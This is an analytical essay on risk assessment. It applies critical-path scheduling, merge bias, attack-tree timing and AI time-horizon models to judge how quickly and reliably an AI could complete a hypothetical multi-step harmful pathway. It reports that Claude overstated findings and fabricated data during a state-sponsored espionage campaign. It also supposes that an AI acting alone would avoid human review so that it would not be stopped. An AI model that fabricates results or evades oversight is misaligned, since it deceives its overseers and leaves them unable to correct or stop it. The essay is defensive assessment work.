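The critical path method began at the chemical company DuPont in December 1956, according to *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989), an account by the method's originators. Walker worked for DuPont and Kelley for the computer maker Remington Rand Univac. Their first live test was the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, which a team of engineers divided into 393 jobs.

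Only about 10% of the jobs were critical. The computed schedule was two months shorter than the conventional estimate at no extra cost, and speeding up the critical jobs would have saved another two months for 1% more in direct costs. The conventional planners had also failed to identify three of the seven critical deliveries. An assessor who picks a pathway's critical steps by intuition could easily make the same kind of mistake.

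The US Navy developed a similar method, PERT, for its Polaris missile program at almost the same time. The project began in January 1958, and the Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task, Summary Report, Phase 1* (1958) appeared that July. Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues (1959), in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*, then described the method in a journal. PERT used the same two passes, but its designers were scheduling research that nobody had done before, so they asked engineers for three times per activity: optimistic (a), most likely (m) and pessimistic (b). They combined these into an expected time:

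expected time = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If experts thought step C would most likely take 27 hours, but possibly as few as 18 or as many as 54, its expected time would be 30 hours. Typical times for skilled work are usually below the average, and the formula partly corrects for this. It is based on an assumed distribution of times, which the Navy Special Projects Office chose by intuition because it had no data.

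Both passes assume enough workers to start every step as soon as it is ready. Kelley and Walker left staffing out of the basic calculation and adjusted for it afterward. In one case, the schedule required 27 mechanics but only 8 were available, which lengthened the critical path by about 20%. The eight-step example has a similar limit if the attacker can run only one copy of the AI at a time. B and D then can't overlap with C, so the AI's steps take 72 hours and the finish moves from hour 62 to hour 72.

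### The fastest of several routes

Many pathways offer a choice of routes, and each route has its own critical path. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2021), in *Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming*, define the minimum time for an attack as

minimum attack time = min over successful attacks [ max over chains in the attack ( sum of the step times in the chain ) ]

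A successful attack here is a set of steps, with their order, that reaches the goal. The inner part of the formula finds the critical path of each attack, and the outer part picks the attack whose critical path is shortest. For a pathway with only one route, like the eight-step example, the result is that route's critical path. Defenders care about this figure because an attack that takes longer than their response is unlikely to succeed.

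The paper's main example is a bank robbery. The robbers must break in (1.00 units of time), then open the safe, then escape (0.20). They can open the safe by cutting it (0.67), or by finding the key (0.50) and getting the combination (1.00), two steps they can do in parallel.

| Route | Chains | Time for the route |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the safe open | 1.00 + 0.67 + 0.20 = 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Unlock the safe | 1.00 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 1.70 and 1.00 + 1.00 + 0.20 = 2.20 | 2.20 |

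The robbers need both the key and the combination, so the second route takes as long as the longer chain. The minimum attack time is the smaller of the two route times, 1.87.

Speeding up one step can change which route is fastest. If the robbers could get the combination ten times faster, in 0.10, finding the key would take longest and the second route would take only 1.70. AI may speed up some steps much more than others, which is another reason to keep a record of slower routes.

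The shortcut of working up an attack tree branch by branch, which can count a shared step's cost twice, can also make the attack time too short. In an example from Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, three steps take 2, 3 and 4 units. One branch requires the first step and then the second, and the other requires the second and then the third. The shortcut gives

max(2 + 3, 3 + 4) = 7

However, the second step cannot start until the first has finished, so the three steps must run in order, which takes 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. The shortcut treats the second branch as if it could start immediately. A forward pass avoids this error because its table lists the shared step once, with everything that must finish before it. In the forward pass, the steps finish at 2, 5 and 9.

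When a tree has shared steps and many alternative routes, checking every route separately can take too long. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga instead turned the problem into one that standard optimization software can solve. They tested this method on 2,400 artificial trees with up to 262 nodes, and it took no more than about 20 seconds on any of them. For nearly 4% of the trees with 160 nodes or fewer, listing the candidate attacks had not finished after 10,000 seconds.

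### Merge bias

The calculations so far use a single time for each step. When times vary, the average finish can be later than the one calculated from the critical path, even if every step's average is correct. Suppose two parallel chains each have an equal chance of taking 10 or 20 hours, and the next step can't start until both are finished.

| First chain | Second chain | Both finished at hour | Chance |
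|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 25% |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 25% |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 25% |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 25% |

Each chain averages 15 hours, but the next step can start only after 17.5 hours on average. A fast result in one chain is no use if the other is slow. With a third such chain the average rises to 18.75 hours. Planners call this merge bias, because it arises where chains merge. In general,

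E[max(X, Y)] ≥ max(E[X], E[Y])

where X and Y are the times of the two chains and E is again the expected value. Averages add correctly along a single chain, so the problem appears only where a step waits for more than one other.

PERT's designers knew about this bias. The Navy report describes two parallel activities that each take 12 months on average, with a standard deviation of one month. On average, both are finished after about 12.5 months, but PERT calculates 12. The designers guessed, very roughly, that their estimates for the missile program might be too short by a couple of months. They kept the simpler method because the computers they wanted to use couldn't handle an exact one, and because a single critical path was useful to managers.

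Merge bias has a larger effect on the chance of meeting a deadline. In GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, two test paths each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, so the milestone that needs both has a 36% chance. A third path with the same chance would lower it to 22%. In the construction of a US Coast Guard cutter, 57 activities led into one milestone, which was already five days behind. Even if 57 independent paths each had a 99% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all of them did would be only 56%.

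PERT's bias is worst when parallel chains of steps have similar average times and those times vary widely. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a real project like this, in which PERT would have led a manager to think the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor.

In the eight-step example, G waits for E, which finishes at hour 52, and F, which finishes at hour 40. If F always takes close to 40 hours, it never delays G. But if F takes 20 hours half the time and 60 the other half, its average is still 40, so a backward pass based on averages still shows 12 hours of slack. In the 60-hour cases, F is on the critical path and G starts at hour 60 instead of 52, which raises the average finish from hour 62 to hour 66.

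Alternative routes have the opposite effect. If an attacker pursues two routes at once and needs only one, the first to finish determines the time. If each route is equally likely to take 10 or 20 hours, the first finishes in 12.5 hours on average, compared with 15 for either route alone. A critical path calculated from averages therefore tends to be too short where several chains must all finish, and too long where any one of several parallel attempts is enough.

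Both effects are easy to include in a simulation. A computer draws a random time for every step, runs the forward pass, and repeats this thousands of times. An exact calculation is much harder. *Project Makespan Estimation (2017)* cites a proof that no efficient method exists for networks in general unless P = NP, an unproven conjecture that would make many hard computing problems easy. It also cites a comparison on 20 networks of 135 activities, in which PERT's estimates of the average total time were off by 24%, compared with 2.4% for a better approximation. An eight-step pathway takes only moments to simulate, so there is little reason to accept PERT's error.

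The simulation should also reflect causes that affect several steps. The 17.5-hour average assumes that the two chains vary independently. If the same AI does both and is either fast at both or slow at both, the chains always finish together and the average falls to 15 hours.

### When AI works ten times faster

Suppose the AI does every step except F in a tenth of the time a person would need, and F still takes a person 40 hours. The chain A-C-E-G-H falls from 62 hours to 6.2. But G can't start until F finishes at hour 40, and G and H then take another hour, so the earliest finish is hour 41. A tenfold speedup on seven of the eight steps makes the pathway only about 1.5 times faster.

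| AI's speed relative to a person | A-C-E-G-H (hours) | F-G-H (hours) | Earliest finish (hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 62 | 50 | 62 |
| 1.3 times | 47.7 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| 2 times | 31 | 45 | 45 |
| 10 times | 6.2 | 41 | 41 |
| 100 times | 0.6 | 40.1 | 40.1 |

A speedup of up to 1.3 times shortens the total time proportionally. Beyond that, the human step determines the total time, which cannot fall below 40 hours. Kelley and Walker noted the same pattern in construction. As planners speed up the critical jobs, other jobs become critical, and further savings have to come from those.

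The limit resembles Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If a share p of the original time speeds up by a factor s, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Amdahl's law assumes that the parts run one after another, so it would apply directly if the attacker and the AI took turns working. The AI's share would then be 72 of the 112 hours, or 64%. Doing that share ten times faster would cut the total to 47.2 hours, making the whole pathway 2.4 times faster. Even if the AI's share took no time, the pathway would be only 2.8 times faster, because the attacker's 40 hours would remain.

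When steps overlap, applying the law to the original critical path gives the wrong answer. The AI does every step on A-C-E-G-H, so p would be 1 and the predicted finish would be hour 6.2. That prediction leaves out F, which was not on the critical path before the speedup. An assessor can find the earliest possible finish, however fast the AI works, by setting every AI step to zero hours and running the forward pass again, which gives 40 hours.

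Step F therefore matters most for future risk. If the AI could also do F ten times faster, the pathway would finish at hour 6.2 instead of hour 41. That would save far more time than making the AI ten times faster again at the steps it already does.

In calendar time, the human step may take longest even if the AI works no faster than a person. An AI running day and night at that speed would finish E in just over two days, while a person with 24 to 32 productive hours a week would need one and a quarter to one and two-thirds weeks for F. For comparison with a time horizon, though, C remains a 30-hour task however quickly the AI finishes it.

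Human work can also grow because the AI produces more for people to check. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff spent two weeks using several models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of the institute's own research platform. A model either reviewed the source code, probed the system by itself as an agent, or worked under a security researcher who approved each action. Reviewing the code took the least human effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious problems. But many of those problems turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit, and only experienced engineers could tell which ones, so this approach ended up taking the most human time.

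Model usage fees for the whole project were less than £1,000. AISI gave no figure for staff costs, but two weeks of work by several teams almost certainly cost much more. The case is evidence about labor more than elapsed time. An attacker might also need less review than a defender, since a single working flaw could be enough. The two approaches that took more human effort to set up also gave more conclusive results, so the amount of checking depends on how people use the AI.

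Review delays the finish only if later steps have to wait for it and there isn't enough slack to absorb it. If the AI works at ten times human speed, a person could spend six hours checking C's result without delaying the finish, because G would still be waiting for F. A six-hour check of G's result would move the finish from hour 41 to hour 47.

### Scheduling a first nuclear weapon

In *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006) at the US Naval Postgraduate School applied these methods to a state's effort to make a first, small batch of nuclear weapons, which they treated as an industrial project. They laid out the tasks and the links between them, and estimated the time, labor, energy and money each task would need under normal and expedited conditions. The state could choose among alternative technologies, some of which were quicker but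 used more of its limited resources, and could put more resources into critical tasks.

Harney and colleagues then used standard project-management tools to calculate the earliest possible completion time for two levels of resources. They also calculated it for cases in which the state could skip some steps, for example by stealing an intermediate product. Testing the effect of skipped steps is useful for any pathway, because skipping a step can save much less time than the step would have taken. If the attacker in the eight-step example could buy C's result, total labor would fall by 30 hours, but the finish would move only 12 hours earlier, from hour 62 to hour 50, because F would become critical.

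The same schedule can help a defender decide where to intervene. In an earlier thesis from the school, *How to optimally interdict a belligerent project to develop a nuclear weapon*, Skroch (2004) built a model that finds the most effective ways to delay such a project, even when the state running it knows what its opponents are doing and adjusts its plans. The table shows how the finish time in the eight-step example depends on which step a defender delays by 15 hours.

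| Step delayed by 15 hours | Finish with AI at human speed (hour) | Finish with AI ten times faster (hour) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 41 |
| B or D | 62 | 41 |
| C | 77 | 41 |
| F | 65 | 56 |
| G | 77 | 56 |

With the AI at human speed, delaying C is as effective as delaying G, and delaying F achieves little. Once the AI is ten times faster, delaying C has no effect and delaying F adds the full 15 hours to the attacker's total, so a defender still using the old schedule would choose the wrong step to delay.

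Testing one delay at a time can miss the combined effect of several. *The Project Scheduling Interdiction Problem with Delay Groups* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2026) studies disruptions that hit several activities at once because they share a supplier, a team or a computer platform. It cites the Boeing 787, where shortages of shared parts such as fasteners contributed to years of delay. In the eight-step example with the AI at human speed, adding 20 hours to either B or D alone would not change the finish, but adding 20 hours to both would use up their shared slack and move the finish from hour 62 to hour 82. The paper proves that finding the worst combination is computationally hard in general, though an assessor could check every combination in a pathway of eight steps.

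The AI is a shared dependency because it does seven of the eight steps. At human speed, a 15-hour AI outage would delay the finish by 15 hours whenever it happened, because the AI does every step on the critical path. At ten times human speed, the AI would finish E a little after hour 5 and then wait for F, so a 15-hour outage that ended by hour 40 would not delay the finish.

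## Finding the longest stretch that must run without a human

The critical path of the eight-step example is 62 hours whether or not anyone checks the AI's work along the way, but the AI's chance of success depends a good deal on those checks. If a person corrects a mistake from step A at hour 10, the later steps start from a sound result, whereas an unnoticed mistake can spoil everything up to hour 62.

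### When a person's involvement counts

To find the longest unattended stretch, an assessor marks the points in the table of steps where a person could intervene. A person breaks a stretch only if they can both judge the result and correct it. Someone who can see that C's result is wrong, but can neither fix it nor tell the AI what to change, can only ask for another attempt. Even a person with the skill to fix the mistake won't notice it if they see only a flattering summary of the work. A single instruction counts as a correction if it tells the AI something it hadn't worked out.

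Many kinds of human involvement fail this test and so don't break the stretch, such as starting the AI, paying for it, restarting a frozen program, or approving a plan without understanding it. Working on a different step doesn't break it either. The person who does F doesn't look at what the AI did in A, C and E, so A-C-E-G-H is still one unbroken chain.

Automatic tests catch many mistakes, but they don't split a stretch into shorter ones. The AIs in METR's evaluations can run programs and test their own work, so their time horizons already include much of the benefit of such tests. An assessor who also shortened the stretch for every automatic test would count that benefit twice.

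The timing of a review affects whether the reviewer can judge the work. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compares the time between a person's checks on an AI with the length of the whole job. Unchecked errors compound as the job gets longer, and the AI compresses its record of earlier work, which removes evidence a reviewer would need. A person who first checks at hour 52 may be unable to trace how the AI reached its result.

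That paper measures the length of a job in actions, tokens or clock time. To compare the interval between reviews with a time horizon, an assessor has to convert it into human hours. If the AI works ten times faster than a person and someone checks it every four hours, each stretch between checks contains 40 human hours of work.

### Why nobody may be able to step in

There are four common reasons why a stretch has to run unattended:

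- **Speed:** waiting for a person would take too long, for example because defenders would respond first.
- **Access:** nobody can see the AI's work or send it instructions while it runs.
- **Skill:** the people involved can't tell a good result from a bad one.
- **Willingness:** nobody who could help is willing to.

*LHAW* (2026), a study of AI agents working from incomplete instructions, describes three drawbacks of asking a person for clarification: it interrupts them, it delays the work until they reply, and too many questions reduce their trust. An ideal agent would ask only when the value of the answer outweighed these drawbacks.

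Time spent waiting for a human grows relative to the rest of the work as AI gets faster. Suppose an attacker spends two hours checking the result of each of steps A, C and E. If the AI works at human speed, the checks move the finish from hour 62 to hour 68. If the pathway had no step F and the AI worked ten times faster, the same checks would move the finish from hour 6.2 to hour 12.2, nearly doubling the time. An attacker in a hurry would have a much stronger reason to skip them. With F included, the checks would fit within the wait for F and wouldn't delay the finish.

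A novice using an AI is usually limited by skill. The novice is willing to help and can look at whatever the AI produces, but can judge only results that take no expertise, such as whether a program starts. The AI must work unattended from one such result to the next. An expert using the same AI on the same pathway could step in more often, so the longest unattended stretch depends on the attacker as well as the pathway.

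An AI acting alone has no human willing to help it, however skilled the people around it are. It might pay someone to do a step like F, or trick them into it, but that person would know only their own part and couldn't correct the rest. The AI would also have a reason to avoid review, since a person who understood what it was doing might stop it. If the AI had to do F itself, its total labor would rise from 72 hours to 112. The longest unattended stretch would stay at 62 hours, because the stretch from F through H would take only 50.

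### Working through the eight steps

An assessor can find the longest unattended stretch with a variation on the forward pass. The count restarts wherever a capable person reviews a result:

stretch ending at a step = its step time + the longest stretch ending at any unreviewed step it waits for

Any step that a person performs counts as zero, so F adds nothing. The table applies the rule to four ways of reviewing the AI's work, with all figures in human hours.

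| Stretch ending at | Review after every step | Review only after C | Review only after E | No review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| C | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| E | 12 | 32 | 52 | 52 |
| G | 8 | 40 | 8 | 60 |
| H | 2 | 42 | 10 | 62 |
| **Longest** | **30** | **42** | **52** | **62** |

If a human reviews the work after every step, the longest unattended stretch is the AI's longest single step, C, at 30 hours. If a human reviews it only after E, the longest stretch is the chain A-C-E, at 52 hours. With no review, the longest stretch is 62 hours, the same as the critical path, because the AI does every step on that path.

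Reviewing only C, the longest step, still leaves a 42-hour stretch without review, because the chain A-B-D-E-G-H never passes through C. A mistake made in B could reach the end of that chain without anyone seeing it. Reviewing A, C and E cuts the longest stretch to 30 hours, the same as reviewing every step. A novice who could consult an expert only three times would do well to do so at those steps.

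Schedules with the same longest stretch may still differ in value. A single review after A leaves a longest stretch of 52 hours (C-E-G-H), the same as a single review after E. *AgentBaton* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that the earlier review might be more useful. Its experiments passed half-finished tasks between stronger AI models and cheaper ones. When a stronger model took over from a cheaper one, the results were generally worse than when the stronger model did the whole task, and the cost was sometimes higher. When the stronger model started and handed over at a suitable point, accuracy largely held up. A poor start seems hard to repair, at least for AI models, though human experts may be better at recognizing when to throw work away.

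The choice of schedule can also change the comparison with a time horizon. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours, roughly the work week that Faisal reports, only the first schedule keeps every stretch within it. Given the error in such estimates, the difference between 40 and 42 hours is far too small to matter, but the difference between 30 and 62 hours might matter.

### How often people step in during real attacks

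The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, detected in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a state-sponsored group used Claude for 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic put the human share at 10–20% of total effort, mostly in setting up each campaign and deciding at important points whether to proceed. In one example, the AI worked for 1 to 4 hours and the human operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, the AI worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes.

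Anthropic also estimated that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. That number gives a lower limit on the longest stretch. If people review a chain of dependent work n times, they divide it into n + 1 parts, and the longest part can't be shorter than the average:

longest unattended stretch ≥ length of the chain / (n + 1)

Six reviews would split a 140-hour chain into seven stretches, at least one of which would last 20 hours or more. The real length of the chain is unknown. Anthropic gives the AI's running time in hours but describes the equivalent human work only as vast.

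The decision points count as breaks only if the operators could judge what they were approving. They apparently had to check Claude's claims carefully, because it often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A state-sponsored group presumably has people who can do such checks. If a novice had given approval at the same six points without being able to judge the work, the whole campaign would count as one unattended stretch.

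Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, so its estimate could miss human work done elsewhere. Later cases suggest that the human role has narrowed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of its cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had taken. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work. When people are involved only at the beginning and the end, the longest unattended stretch is as long as the critical path through the AI's steps. But Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what is typical.

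Research at RAND, a nonprofit policy institute, gives a better idea of how much help a novice has to provide. In an earlier RAND study, people had eight hours and the chatbots available in August 2025 to work on security exercises that involved breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system. Access to AI made no statistically significant difference to their results. Almost everyone failed the harder exercises, including people with some technical background.

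*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND then gave the same exercises to AI agents. The agents were Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, a tool that lets the models execute programs themselves. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge. The agents solved every exercise in under an hour, for a total of less than $20, and the only human help was minimal oversight to work around processes that had hung.

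Dealing with a hung process takes no judgment about the work, so each exercise was in effect one unattended stretch. In the earlier study the unattended stretches were very short, because a chatbot waits for the user after every answer. People failed anyway, probably because most of them couldn't judge the answers or act on them. Frequent contact with a human is therefore weak evidence that the AI works only briefly without human judgment. The models had also improved between the two tests, and Sperisen and colleagues don't separate that improvement from the effect of letting the AI work alone. Their exercises had no active defenders, so a long unsupervised run was less risky than it would be in a real network.

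### What splitting a step changes

A serious weakness of the figure for a fully reviewed pathway is that it depends on how finely the assessor has divided the work. Suppose the assessor replaces C with three consecutive ten-hour steps. Total labor is still 112 hours and the critical path is still 62, but the longest step is now E, at 12 hours. Splitting E in half would reduce the longest step to 10 hours, which is the 80% horizon of an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours (with β at 1). The pathway would look much more feasible, although neither the work nor the AI had changed.

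Splitting a step shortens the longest unattended stretch only if someone capable can review the work at the new boundary. If nobody can review anything before E is finished, the unattended stretch from A to E is 52 hours however many steps C is split into. Each new piece must also end in a result that can be checked and handed on, which may not be possible when a design step is split into thirds.

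Even good boundaries have a cost. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic theory of how AI changes the division of labor, includes a hand-off time, which a worker spends passing a job on to the next:

time for a job = sum of its task times + hand-off time

Every worker except the last has to hand off the work. If each hand-off takes an hour, splitting C into 30 one-hour pieces adds 29 hours to both total labor and the critical path. Splitting leaves those totals unchanged only if hand-offs take no time.

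A fixed hand-off time is probably too optimistic for long projects, because later workers have more to catch up on. Suppose instead that each new worker spends an hour catching up for every ten hours of work already done. The table compares the two assumptions for C.

| Pieces | Longest piece, fixed hand-off (hours) | Total, fixed hand-off (hours) | Longest piece, growing catch-up (hours) | Total, growing catch-up (hours) |
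|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 11 | 32 | 12 | 33 |
| 6 | 6 | 35 | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| 30 | 2 | 59 | 3.9 | 73.5 |
| 300 | 1.1 | 329 | 3.1 | 478.5 |

When catch-up time grows with the work already done, the longest piece always takes more than three hours, however many people share the work, because the last person needs almost three hours to learn what the others did. For a task of L hours and a catch-up rate r, the lower limit is r × L. At the same 10% rate, a 2,000-hour project would need workers who could each stay for more than 200 hours.

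Written notes reduce the time needed to catch up, but they can leave out something that matters later. Zheng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents*, tested this with an AI agent on 150 software tasks. The agent carried forward a compact summary of its current understanding instead of the full history, and its success rate was 80.0%. When it could also look up the original evidence behind the summary, the rate rose to 86.9%, eliminating about a third of the failures with almost no change in running time or the amount of text processed. The agent often retrieved evidence from much earlier in the task, which a record of only the latest actions would have missed.

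Finished work can itself provide some of the context. In RAND's retest, one AI model built on progress another model had already made on an exercise, which saved time and money.

Keeping a plan coherent is harder to express in hours. Workers may make choices that are sensible in isolation but don't fit together, or undo an earlier decision without knowing the reason for it. The result is a failure in a later step. A person or an AI also has to decide how to divide the work, which may require understanding all of it.

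### How short can each worker's part be?

An April 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, led to a useful exchange about this limit. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argued that AIs could now complete very long software engineering (SWE) projects when the results were easy to check. A commenter replied that if an AI can spend unlimited amounts on a task, its horizon should instead be defined as the T for which an unlimited supply of people could complete the task if each worked on it for only T hours.

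The commenter argued that many of these long projects were fairly short by that standard. If the job is to rebuild an existing program and there are tests for every feature, a newcomer can pick one failing test, see how the original program behaves, and fix that part without breaking the rest. A project that would take one person months might be done by a team whose members each stay only a few days. The commenter expected such a team to make many mistakes where there were no tests and to write code that was hard to maintain, and saw roughly the same faults in the AIs' work.

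Greenblatt agreed that a few days was reasonably likely for these tasks, but objected to the unlimited supply of people. He had in mind AIs that cost between 1% and 100% as much as human labor, so he thought the human team should have a limit too. In his version, an AI has a one-week horizon if it has a 50% chance of matching a team in which each person leaves after a week and total labor is capped at about 100 times what the task would normally take.

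The cap rules out absurd cases, such as a team that succeeds by trying almost everything. It may matter less for work that needs a lot of context. In the table above, 300 people could finish C with just over three hours each, using about 16 times the normal labor. Raising the cap wouldn't bring the time per person below three hours, because catching up takes that long.

The commenter inferred from the new definition that AIs did well on the longest projects mainly because those projects were easy to divide and delegate. The commenter therefore expected less impressive results on work that a huge team of people with little context couldn't do. Greenblatt instead argued that even a short horizon under the new definition could have large effects. An AI with a one-week horizon under that definition might speed up AI research a lot, while a one-week horizon under the usual definition would matter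 much less.

Greenblatt also questioned whether human teams were the right comparison. He thought AIs might soon be better than people at leaving notes for one another and picking up half-finished projects, and were already extremely good at absorbing a complicated situation from a clear written description. He suggested it might be simpler to keep the usual definition and estimate separate horizons for different kinds of task. The commenter accepted that even short horizons could have a large impact, and thought dividing the tasks in question might not slow the work much. If AI's strength was in divided work, the commenter expected AI to be weaker at learning on the job and to need close human involvement for longer.

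The exchange doesn't settle how far a project can be divided this way. A reader on Redwood Research's blog suggested that once AIs could handle pieces of a certain length, a coordinating AI could break a project of any size into such pieces, and guessed that eight hours would be enough for most tasks. This would work if good notes kept the catch-up time roughly constant. If catch-up time grew at the 10% rate used above, workers with eight hours each could never finish a project longer than 80 hours. The commenter who objected to Jurkovic's one-year threshold made a similar assumption, and doubted that any part of a catastrophe that couldn't be divided further would take a year.

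An assessor could estimate T for each step of a pathway and record it beside the step time. For C, T might be an hour if the step is a search that many people could share, and close to 30 hours if it is a single design. The commenter said that finding software vulnerabilities divides well, since people can look in different places and then concentrate on the most promising leads. Comparing a 30-hour step that divides well with an AI's ordinary time horizon could therefore make the step look harder for the AI than it is, even if no human were available to review the work.

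## From step times to the chance that an AI finishes

To estimate how likely an AI is to complete the eight-step example, an assessor needs a rule that converts human hours into a chance of success. The simplest such rule is the half-life model, which Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed soon after METR introduced time horizons.

### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an AI runs the same risk of failing in every human-hour of a task, however far it has got. If the chance of getting through one hour is s, the chance of getting through d hours is s^d. At the 50% horizon h that chance is one half, so s^h = 1/2 and s = 2^(−1/h). Therefore

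chance of completing d hours of work = 2^(−d/h)

An AI with a 40-hour horizon has a 98.3% chance of getting through any given hour of a task, a 50% chance of finishing a 40-hour task and a 25% chance of finishing an 80-hour task. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of finishing it. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, except that it is measured in hours of human work instead of clock time.

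Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the task. This would also explain why an AI that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of succeeding at each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of succeeding at both.

Ord drew this curve over the results from METR's original 170 tasks and judged, without a formal test, that it fitted about as well as METR's curve. Ord's curve has one adjustable number, while METR's has two. The model implies that an 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. For an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the model gives an 80% horizon of 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes.

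### Which hours to count

Every step the AI does has to succeed, so its chance of finishing is the product of its chances on the separate steps. In the half-life model, multiplying the chances amounts to adding the hours. For steps A, B, C, D, E, G and H,

2^(−(10 + 6 + 30 + 4 + 12 + 8 + 2)/40) = 2^(−72/40) ≈ 29%

The AI's total labor is therefore the right figure for a run that nobody corrects. The result covers only the AI's part of the pathway. If the person doing F had a 90% chance of success, the chance for the whole pathway would be 26%.

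The total should include the full time for each step that runs in parallel. B, C and D take 40 hours between them, so the AI has an even chance of completing all three. Counting only C, the one on the critical path, would give a 59% chance. Doing B and D at the same time as C saves time, but the AI can still fail at them, and E can't start without their results. Likewise, a faster AI isn't any more likely to finish.

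Putting the wrong total into the formula can change the answer a good deal:

| Hours | What they cover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | Every step, including the person's | 14% |
| 72 | Every step the AI does | 29% |
| 62 | The critical path, which leaves out B and D | 34% |
| 30 | C alone | 59% |

The longest unattended stretch is also the wrong figure to use. Without reviews it is 62 hours too, which slightly overstates the chance of finishing. Reviewing every step cuts it to 30 hours, but the chance of finishing stays below 59% because the AI must still succeed at the other six steps.

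Uncertainty about the horizon matters even more than the choice of total. If the horizon estimate were off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the size of error ErnestScribbler considered, the AI's chance of finishing its 72 hours of work could be anywhere from about 6% to 58%. For an 80% chance, the AI would need a 50% horizon of about 224 hours. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would take about nine months to grow from 40 hours to that length.

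### Why the number of steps can change the answer

In the half-life model, it makes no difference how an assessor divides the work. Ord gives the example of an hour's work, which could be one 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks, or a 20-minute task and forty 1-minute tasks. For a curve to have this property, the chance p must satisfy

p(a + b) = p(a) × p(b)

for all lengths a and b. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the logarithm of p must fall by the same amount for every extra hour. Only a constant risk per hour does that.

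METR's own log-logistic curve doesn't have this property. An AI with a one-hour horizon and a slope β of 1 has a 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, chance of completing a one-hour task, so its chance of completing two of them is 25%. But its chance of completing one two-hour task is 1/(1 + 2), or 33%.

The gap grows with the number of pieces. The next table compares the two curves with a third, the Weibull curve, p = 2^(−(t/h)^k). If k is 1, this is the half-life model. The risk of failure falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. All three rows assume a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

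| Curve | One 72-hour task | Seven steps | 72 one-hour pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 36% | 22% | 17% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 37% | 14% | 0.4% |

The curves all give the AI about a one-in-three chance of finishing a single 72-hour task, but their estimates differ widely when the same hours are split into small tasks. On the log-logistic and Weibull curves in the table, the AI is most likely to fail at the start of a task, so splitting the work into more tasks lowers its chance of finishing them all.

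One reason the chances differ is that parts of the same task are related. An AI that gets through the first hour of a two-hour task has probably met a task that suits it, so the second hour is more likely to go well. Success at one task is much weaker evidence about an unrelated one. Multiplying the chances for separate steps is reasonable if the steps need different skills. If they all involve similar work on the same system, reading the chance for the total hours off the curve is probably more accurate. Most pathways fall between these two cases, so with METR's curve the eight-step example has a chance of roughly 22–36%. It would be a mistake to divide a pathway into steps in whichever way gives the more convenient answer.

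### Does the risk change as a task goes on?

The hazard rate is the risk of failing at a given point among runs that have not yet failed. The half-life model assumes it is constant. Ord presented this assumption as a starting point and pointed to one exception. People in METR's data succeeded at about half of tasks lasting 1.5 hours. A constant hazard rate would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%.

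In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis for AI as well. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits the change to an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and was 0.37 for people. A Weibull curve always fits at least as well as a half-life curve, which is a special case of it, but Ord was persuaded because every model deviated from the half-life curve in the same direction by a statistically significant amount.

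If the hazard falls, an AI does better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The effect is largest at high reliability. For a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 gives a 99% horizon of about 2 minutes, while the half-life model gives 35 minutes. Hamilton found that METR's log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

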